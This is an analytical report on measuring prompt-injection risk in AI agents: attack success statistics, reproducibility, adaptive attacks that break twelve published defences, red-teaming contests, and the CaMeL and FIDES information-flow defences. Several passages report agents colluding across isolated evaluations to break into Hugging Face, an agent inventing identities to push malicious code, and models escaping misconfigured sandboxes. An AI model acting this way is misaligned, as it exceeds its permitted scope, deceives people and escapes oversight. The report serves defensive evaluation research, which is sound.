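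When an attacker learns from earlier attempts, the formula errs in the opposite direction and underestimates the risk, because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first. The team that raised CAISI's figure from 11% to 81% did so by studying what had failed. A developer therefore can't treat a converted figure as an upper or lower bound without knowing how the attacker behaves. It is better to make the repeated attempts and publish the result, along with the number of attempts and whether the attacker could see the replies between them.

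When attackers can try repeatedly, a test also needs more attacks. Suppose the clinic wants at most a 5% chance of a leak within 100 attempts. Even if attackers never learn and every attempt has the same chance of success, that chance must be below about 0.05%. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier for benchmarks, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 independent attacks, all of which must fail.

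CAISI also concludes that the five tasks should be looked at separately. The attack that made the agent run a malicious script often succeeded, and it would give an attacker control of the user's computer. The attack on the five files succeeded less often but would do great damage. Averaging either success rate with the rate for sending a harmless email hides how often the serious attack succeeds, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

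### Why a second run gives a different number

A team that wanted to check the 81% could start from NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the public code for CAISI's version of the framework, but the team could no longer rent the model. Even with the same model, the second result would differ from the first for several reasons, some easier to control than others.

| What can change between runs | How testers can control or measure it |
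|---|---|
| Sampling: the model picks its words partly at random | Record the settings and run every scenario many times |
| Numerical effects on shared servers | Run the model on dedicated hardware with software built for identical results, or count these effects as part of the randomness |
| Silent updates to the model | Request a dated version, and rerun a few reference scenarios to detect a change |
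| Harness: prompts, tools, step limits, retries | Publish the code and the configuration |
| Environment: websites, accounts, software packages | Restore a saved copy before every run and record what each tool returned |
| Scoring errors | Check outcomes with fixed programs and have people read a sample of transcripts |

Numerical effects can change a model's answer even at temperature zero, a common setting meant to remove randomness by making the model always pick the word it rates most probable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other users' requests the machine is processing at once. When two words are nearly tied, the rounding determines which one the model picks, and everything after that word can differ. Horace He, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025),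 sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

One different word in an agent's output can change which tool it calls, what data it gets back and what it does next. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers. Someone who repeated the study with the same settings should not expect the same transcripts. But the paper's analysis uses frozen logs of the original runs, so anyone with those logs can repeat the scoring exactly.

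This is the difference between exact replay and statistical reproducibility. Exact replay means that the same inputs give the same outputs at every step, so an engineer can examine how one hijacking happened and check that a fix works. Statistical reproducibility is weaker. It means that two teams' rates agree within the error expected from chance, which is what the clinic's test needed to be repeatable.

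Security testers need exact replays to explain failures and varied runs to estimate how often failures occur. If a laboratory makes its system perfectly deterministic and repeats a scenario 25 times, it gets the same outcome 25 times, which counts as only one trial. A clinic using the ordinary commercial service would still face the variation that the laboratory had switched off.

Researchers have started to measure this variation. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on the run, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. Many claims of progress rest on improvements of two or three points from a single run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)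 draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and 12 measures of reliability, and reports that reliability had improved far less than capability. Both projects mainly measured how well agents do ordinary work. The variation could be larger or smaller under attack, and CAISI's 25 attempts at five tasks are too few to show which.

CAISI changed AgentDojo's test harness, which can affect a result as much as the model does. CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs in the scenarios, changed how the software ran them, and added their own malicious tasks. These were sensible improvements, but they prevent direct comparison between results from CAISI's version and the original, even for the same model.

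A test environment connected to the internet can change even if nobody edits the test. Testers often measure hacking skill by hiding a piece of text, called a flag, that the agent is meant to obtain by breaking into a system. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes agents that found the answers online instead. On one such test of 40 tasks, CAISI identified three cases of this by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. The scoring program accepted the flags because they were correct. A task may also become easier once somebody posts a solution, so a team that runs the test after that will not measure the same thing as a team that ran it before.

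### Agents that share a test

Every calculation so far assumes that no run affects another. Starting a new conversation for each run isn't enough to ensure this. If the clinic's assistant saves a note to its memory during the tenth test message, the eleventh message tests a slightly different assistant. Proper isolation means that each run starts from the same saved state and cannot read or change anything that another run can reach, including shared storage and public websites.

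Large laboratories have failed at this. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

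Communication like this is a security problem, and it also undermines the statistics. Once one agent has found a way to pass and told the rest, a thousand further successes add hardly any evidence about what an agent can do alone. If the outcomes of 1,200 agents have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about ten, based on the design effect from the discussion of benchmark templates. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has published an estimate of the real correlation.

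In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks, using seven models and 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

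Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. That interval would be correct if the runs were independent and had a common rate, but neither condition held. An agent left messages on a public site offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, by an amount that can't be calculated from the counts alone.

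The pooled rate also depends on how the runs were divided among the models, and it matches no single model's rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35 and five other models for the remaining 44. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the ten affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. The rate was therefore 21% for Mythos 5 (with an interval from about 10% to 36%, again assuming independence), 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five.

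The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most that the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. To estimate a rate that applies outside this test, it would have to fix the instructions, report each model separately, give every run fresh accounts, and remove whatever an agent had left online before starting the next run. It would also have to choose the number of runs in advance. AISI stopped the tests when it discovered the incident, which was right for safety but makes the final count harder to interpret.

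Running a very large number of tests doesn't solve the problem. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported three incidents in which a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. That is about two incidents per 100,000 runs. But the models got out because somebody had misconfigured the environment, and runs in a properly sealed one couldn't have produced such an incident. The useful rate would count only the runs with a way out. It could be far higher, and it can't be calculated from the total number of runs.

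### What official guidance asks for

Three official documents bear on how rigorous such tests should be. NIST AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, addresses uncertainty most directly. NIST's *New Report* separates two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A developer can estimate benchmark accuracy very precisely and still know little about generalized accuracy.

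The mathematics is short. Let B be the variance between questions, W the average variance between repeated runs of the same question, n the number of questions and m the number of runs of each. If the questions are a random sample, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

> B/n + W/(nm).

More runs shrink only the W term. If the two imaginary assistants each face 100 attacks, one run per attack gives both a standard error of three percentage points. With 25 runs per attack, the error drops to 0.6 points for the evenly weak assistant but stays at three for the patchy one, and only new attacks can reduce it. NIST found similar differences in real tests. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about formal logic, but compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently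 and their scores varied more from one table question to the next.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In tests with 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals than simple averaging but required extra assumptions. None of the benchmarks concerned security. The method could improve the error bars on a hijacking test, but they would still describe an average, which does not limit how often an attacker can succeed when he picks his own questions.

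NIST AI 800-2 is a broader and less mathematical set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. Its three parts cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI issued it as a first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. CAISI's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge, and that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. Searching for new attacks, which raised the attack success rate in CAISI's hijacking test from 11% to 81%, is a different type of evaluation. CAISI expects to write further guidelines for other types.

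The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most regulatory weight of the three, because companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models and calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the clinic, internal validity would mean that the test really counts leaks, and external validity would mean that the result carries over to real patients and attackers. A developer could satisfy reproducibility by publishing enough for another team to repeat the work, and still fail on external validity if the attacks were old. AI 800-3 supplies a way to calculate one part of what an evaluator needs to meet the code's goals.

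There is less guidance specific to attacks on agents. The international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES) published a best-practice document on automated evaluations in July 2026, but its scope excludes red teaming and agent evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The network writes that many of the practices still apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, the design of the harness and the configuration of the isolated environment. NIST (2026) has since drafted AI 200-2, a testing framework that covers agents, and accepted comments on it until 6 October 2026.

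## Twelve defences under adaptive attack

CAISI's new attacks showed that a model was weaker than the old attacks had suggested. A defence can also be weaker than earlier attacks suggested. A defence is anything developers add to a model or its harness to stop attacks, such as extra instructions, a filter or further training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

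### Claims and results

Some of these defences are meant to stop prompt injection. Others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to do something its developer forbids. They rely on four techniques:

| Technique | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Prompting: add instructions, mark off the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
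| Training: train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering: have a separate model flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret knowledge: run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON 95% |

MetaSecAlign's paper had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's standard attacks. Data Sentinel's paper had reported almost no missed attacks, even among some that were meant to be adaptive. The title of MELON's paper calls it a "provable defense", yet attacks against MELON on one model succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. Any proof behind the title must therefore assume a weaker attacker or establish a weaker property.

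The team used four kinds of search. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would bring it closer to the attacker's goal. Reinforcement learning trains another model to write attacks and rewards it when they work. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attacks and asks a language model for variations on them. Human red teamers rely on their own ideas. All four repeat a loop of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best and trying again. For each defence, the team chose the methods it expected to work best, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. One automated attacker learned to raise its score without achieving anything useful, and the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

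In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Both they and the evolutionary search attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 attempts at each. This comparison favours the humans, because many people attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

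The attackers had generous access. Against the filters, for example, the search could see how confident the filter was that each attempt was an attack, whereas the dental clinic's attacker would see only the replies. The team also assumed plenty of computing power, because it was testing whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Even so, when the evolutionary search succeeded, the median number of attempts was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. The team left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, because its attacks could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

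Comparing the old success rates with the new ones changes two things at once. The attacks are better, and a search counts as successful if any of its 800 attempts works. It is fairer to run the same search with and without a defence, which Nasr and colleagues did on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack in this table is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
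|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Without any defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search hijacked it in three out of four scenarios. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced that to about half. This is probably a real benefit, although the search's results vary a good deal from run to run. The team expects a larger search to do much better against GPT-5 Mini, but did not run one. Most of the defences made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard helped most, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

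### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

People who design a defence have usually seen the public attacks. They may train on them, or adjust the defence until it blocks them. A real attacker chooses an attack after the defence is in place. Let s(a, d) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence d, and let A be a public set of attacks. As long as the attacker can use everything in A,

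> average of s(a, d) over A ≤ maximum of s(a, d) over all available attacks.

The designer chooses d to make the left side small, while the attacker takes d as given and looks for the maximum. Lowering the average may leave the maximum unchanged. In the extreme case, a filter that memorises 100 known attacks and blocks only those would score a perfect 0% on the public set but fail to stop any new attack.

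Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Most machine learning systems can tolerate some overfitting because new data usually resemble the old, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that don't. Keeping a defence secret gives limited protection, as the 76% attack success rate against MELON illustrates, and security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design.

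Researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers, which can be fooled by small changes to a picture. Training classifiers on a fixed collection of altered pictures didn't protect them against new alterations. Searching for new alterations throughout training gave them some real robustness, but only to the kinds of alteration included in the search. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that poor evaluations often held back progress even on these simple problems, and that language models have made the situation worse.

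### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

A failed attack can still be good evidence if the attackers would probably have succeeded against an unsafe system. Kaur makes this precise with two numbers. The elicitation rate q₁ is the probability that a test procedure produces a failure when the system is unsafe, and q₀ is the same probability when the system is acceptably safe. (An acceptably safe system may still fail occasionally, so q₀ can be above zero.) When a procedure finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds, and calls it the procedure's discrimination:

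> |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

Suppose the clinic hires a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, that result multiplies the odds that the assistant is unsafe by 0.10/0.90, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A clinic that started at a 50% chance that its assistant was unsafe should now believe 10%. If the team instead breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and 85% of acceptable ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. That is only 0.58 bits, and the 50% falls to 40%. Even five independent failures by the second team would give 2.92 bits, less than one failure by the first. Both teams could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate against unsafe systems. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.

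The formula counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages and writes each one after reading the reply to the last. The 90% is the chance that the expert succeeds at least once in the campaign. The messages share the expert's ideas and blind spots, so if the expert never thinks to write in Polish, all 100 can fail for the same reason. Counting each message as a trial at 90% and 10% would turn 3.17 bits into 317, enough to divide the odds by about 10⁹⁵. An independent trial requires a fresh start, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over.

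Even fresh starts may not be enough. Suppose an automated search always finds 90% of flaws and never finds the other 10%. If the first run finds nothing, that is useful evidence, but a second and third run add none, because they would miss the same flaws.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know is flawed. The clinic could reinstall an old version of its assistant with a known leak and give it to red teams without telling them. If nine teams out of ten find the leak, the estimate of q₁ is 90%, with an exact 95% interval from 55% to nearly 100%. Without a control, "our red team found nothing" might mean the assistant is safe or the red team is poor. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

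A control can also mislead, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than the reference model did. The rate q₀ is harder to estimate because estimating it requires a system known to be acceptable. But testers can use an upper limit on q₀ instead, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

The human part of the study by Nasr and colleagues provides a positive control for the automated search, because people found a working attack in all 29 shared scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them. If it failed on a similar new scenario, the odds that a person could break that scenario would fall by a factor of at most 3.2. Someone who initially put the chance at 50% should still put it at 24% or more.

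### Thousands of attackers

Public competitions let testers collect attacks from far more people than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They tried to make the agents leak private data, adopt harmful objectives, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. Automated judges scored the attacks and human experts handled appeals. The paper reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded and that every model failed repeatedly.

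The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt per target behaviour produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attempts produced close to 100% for most models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. If the clinic used a second agent from the same developer to check the first, one attack might therefore work on both.

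Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.7%. The paper defines its rate per user session, so the difference could arise if sessions contained several attempts, but it does not reconcile the two figures. A success rate quoted from this competition is therefore ambiguous unless it is labelled as per attempt or per session.

CAISI published the main results of the 2026 successor competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that most scenarios required the agent to carry out the attacker's task and then give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final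 results.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Many attacks also depend partly on luck, since they often failed when rerun on the same model they had worked on before. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded.

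The paper describes its success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange, because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. That is reasonable as far as access goes, but the rates are averages over everybody's attempts, including beginners' experiments, and a skilled attacker could do better. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. The interval for tool-using agents runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is what about 90,000 independent attempts would give, but participants made about 585 attempts each on average. A correlation of only 0.01 between attempts by the same person would make the interval for the overall rate about 2.6 times as wide as the formula for independent attempts gives.

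Gray Swan opened another contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. A lower attack success rate in future contests could therefore be due to better models or less skilled attackers. Including the same older model in every contest would help to show which.

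### When success rates can be compared

An attack method that succeeds 65% of the time in one experiment is not necessarily better than one that succeeds 40% of the time in another, because the two experiments may have measured different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons have this problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue and how often each occurs, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to combine repeated attempts. The paper then gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

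The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Red teamers violate this when they compare the best of many attempts by one method with a single attempt by another, which is like comparing patients' survival two years after taking a new drug with other patients' survival after three. The jump from near zero to over 90% for the twelve defences has the same problem. It is good evidence that the defences can fail, but it doesn't measure how much adaptation alone contributed.

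The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its probability accurately. Suppose 10% of attacks on assistant A and 6% of attacks on assistant B cause a leak, but the automated judge misses half of A's leaks and none of B's. The measured rates are then 5% and 6%, so A looks safer. Running more attacks would make testers more confident in the wrong ranking, because confidence intervals account for chance but not for a biased judge.

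Directly comparing success rates from the human contest run by Nasr and colleagues can be misleading. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard was protecting it. It is more likely that participants behaved differently in the two cases than that the filter made the agent more vulnerable. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting variations of it. A few people who spent a long time shortening attacks that already worked could therefore have produced a high success rate.

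### What automation adds

Red teaming is most convincing when it succeeds, because a single confirmed leak disproves the claim that a system never leaks. Kaur expresses the strength of a reproduced failure as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure the system cannot produce. If ε is 1%, the finding multiplies the odds that the system can fail in this way by 100. Testers should rerun the attack several times, since one that works half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. The developer also gets a concrete example to investigate, which an average success rate doesn't provide.

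Automated platforms make it easier to find and reproduce such failures. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, covering 14 fields of work. An automated attacker tries different attacks and places to hide them, and programs check the outcome, for example whether an unauthorised payment went through. Testers can restore any saved state of a simulated service, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. They can therefore replay an attack after a repair, although the agent's model may still respond differently from run to run.

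DTap's benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, drawn from more than 300 categories of risk in over 60 security policies. Attacks by third parties succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's ADK, the weakest framework tested. Claude Code was the most robust agent overall, but attacks still succeeded against it more than 25% of the time. These rates are consistent with the much lower ones from the 2026 competition, because the competition counted every failed attempt, whereas DTap's automated attacker had already refined its attacks against a stand-in agent.

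The platform covers attack routes that a small red team might miss. Chen and colleagues found that attacks hidden in an agent's tools or skills (reusable instructions) succeeded more often than attacks in the data it read. If the clinic's red team tested only incoming emails, it would miss both. However, DTap's published benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, and developers can now tailor defences to it. Testers will have to keep improving the automated attacker and running it against new defences.

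No one can yet measure what share of possible attacks a platform covers. Security testers have no agreed list of attacks to count against, whereas ordinary software testers can count the lines in a program and report how many their tests ran. DTap's attacker draws on more than 200 strategies, while Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in their competition into 27. They also found that the most successful strategies were mostly different for coding agents, agents that operate a computer and agents that call other tools. Even an agreed list of strategies would not be enough to measure coverage, because each strategy includes far more possible texts than anyone could try.

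## CaMeL and FIDES: security enforced outside the model

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to detect injections or make the model ignore them. A different approach is to assume that some injection will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the agent can do when it does. Software outside the model checks each action against fixed rules. Cleverer wording alone doesn't help an attacker, because the rules apply to the action and not to the text that led to it.

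Database engineers made a similar change to stop SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text, so that the database would treat the text only as data. Better detection of malicious input had not solved the problem, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The same separation isn't possible inside a language model, because English has no grammar that distinguishes instructions from data, so the harness has to separate them.

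### Monitors, labels and noninterference

The clinic's rule that a patient's record may go only to her registered address was a simple reference monitor. In 1972 Anderson wrote that a reference monitor must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify. The clinic's rule failed the first requirement because it did not cover every message the scheduling agent could send.

A monitor often needs information about where an email's contents came from to determine whether the email may be sent. Information-flow control provides this by labelling data according to source and secrecy. Anything computed from several pieces of data gets their combined label, so a summary of a patient's record and a public price list is secret, and a reply based partly on a stranger's email is untrusted. The monitor allows or refuses actions based on these labels.

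The strongest property that people usually ask of such labels is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. Imagine two copies of the clinic that differ only in their secrets. Noninterference holds if an outside observer sees the same thing from both. Because a model picks its words partly at random, "the same" has to mean "with the same probabilities". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, which describes a monitor for agents, write the property with a tolerance δ:

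> distance(what the observer sees if the secret is s₀, what the observer sees if it is s₁) ≤ δ

This must hold for every pair of secrets and every context, and δ = 0 gives perfect noninterference. The corresponding condition for integrity is that untrusted text must not influence trusted actions.

Testing can't easily confirm noninterference, because a leak may be visible only when someone compares two runs. For example, the assistant's silence about Ms B reveals information about her only when compared with its polite reply about an invented name. Li and colleagues use noninterference as a standard but don't claim their system achieves it.

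### CaMeL, step by step

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and published CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains both designs with an example similar to the one below.

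Suppose the clinic's receptionist tells the assistant, "Ms B has emailed to ask for a document. Please send it to the address she gives." CaMeL handles this in five steps.

1. The planner reads the receptionist's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: get the email, find the name of the document, find the address, fetch the document, send it.
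2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it with its source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and picks out the document's name and the address. It must answer in a fixed form, such as an email address, and the planner never sees the answers.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email. It tags the document with the people who may read it.
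5. Before the program calls the send tool, the interpreter checks the clinic's policy for that tool. If the address is Ms B's registered one, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the receptionist.

Suppose a stranger forged the email. If it contains an instruction to delete the calendar, nothing happens, because the planner never read the email and the program has no step that deletes anything. If it contains the stranger's address, the quarantined model may well return it. Willison's original design would then have sent the document there, since the forgery changed only the data, not the plan. CaMeL catches this at the fifth step, because the interpreter has a record that the address came from the email.

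CaMeL therefore offers two guarantees. Untrusted text cannot add a step that the planner didn't write, and no tool call runs unless the policy allows it, given the tags on the data. These guarantees protect the clinic only if the receptionist's request is genuine, the planner writes a sensible program, the interpreter works, the tools tag data correctly and the policy is right. They don't depend on trusting the quarantined model, which is the part that the attacker can reach.

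### FIDES and its labels

CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, and can look at some results before choosing the next.

FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. When data is combined, the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if the dentist and the receptionist may read an email, and the dentist and the hygienist may read an X-ray report, only the dentist may read a summary of both.

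Labelling the model's own output is harder, because nobody can reliably trace which words in the input influenced which words in the output. FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the input. This would severely limit an ordinary agent, because everything it did after reading one email from a stranger would count as untrusted.

FIDES gets around this by hiding data from its planner. When a tool returns something whose label would taint the planner's input, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then do three things with it:

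- pass the variable to another tool without reading it;
- have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, with the answer going into a new variable;
- open the variable and read it, after which its label applies to everything the planner does.

The harness checks each tool call against the policy before it runs. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The first is that a consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted choice of tool and trusted arguments. The second is that a tool may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. The clinic could relax the first rule for email by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

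Labels can also record how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from eight options carries three. Suppose the planner's next step depends on whether a message asks for an appointment. The planner can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and open only that answer. The clinic's policy may treat the answer as harmless, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one bit. But the attacker can still choose the bit and so decide whether the agent books an appointment.

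FIDES guarantees that every tool call satisfies the policy, as long as the labels are right and the software applies them correctly. The guarantee also requires the user's messages, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions to be trustworthy. As with CaMeL, a bad policy makes the guarantee worthless.

### Leaks that labels miss

Neither system achieves noninterference. Costa and colleagues claim a weaker property, explicit secrecy. It holds if an observer would see the same result when the tool calls the agent made in one run are applied to a clinic with different secrets. This rules out copying a diagnosis into an email to an outsider, but the agent could still send a stranger one fixed message if a patient is pregnant and another if she isn't, because the secret influences only which call the agent makes.

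Costa and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that noninterference would in effect forbid the agent to use any tool with publicly visible effects after using any tool that might read a secret. The clinic's assistant could open Ms B's record but could not then email a supplier about gloves. Web browsers and some phone software accept the same compromise. (Garby, Gordon and Sands, whose work comes next, credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but the 2025 paper claims only explicit secrecy.)

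CaMeL also tries to track indirect leaks. If a program sends an email only when a balance exceeds some amount, CaMeL treats everything inside that condition as secret and blocks the email. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two gaps.

The first concerns a step that the program skips. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" if a patient is not pregnant. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program makes that change. If the patient is pregnant, the program skips the change, so the variable stays public and the program may send the "yes" to anyone. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. An attacker would still need the planner to write such a program, and the planner doesn't read the attacker's text, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than a ready-made attack.

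The second gap is that the code around the interpreter can retry a failed program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. A single bit would hardly matter, but the retry loop can repeat the leak without limit. Sixteen bits are enough to identify a date of birth within the last hundred years.

Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves demonstrated indirect routes like these, called side channels, and described formal proof as a crucial direction for later work. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proved that all programs in it satisfy a form of noninterference. This form allows leaks through whether a program finishes, and it lets programs make explicit exceptions. Software checked the proof, and the theorem describes the actual program that calls the model. In tests on AgentDojo's banking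 tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only flows that the labels and checks forbid, and AgentDojo judges whether an attack succeeded by its own criteria.

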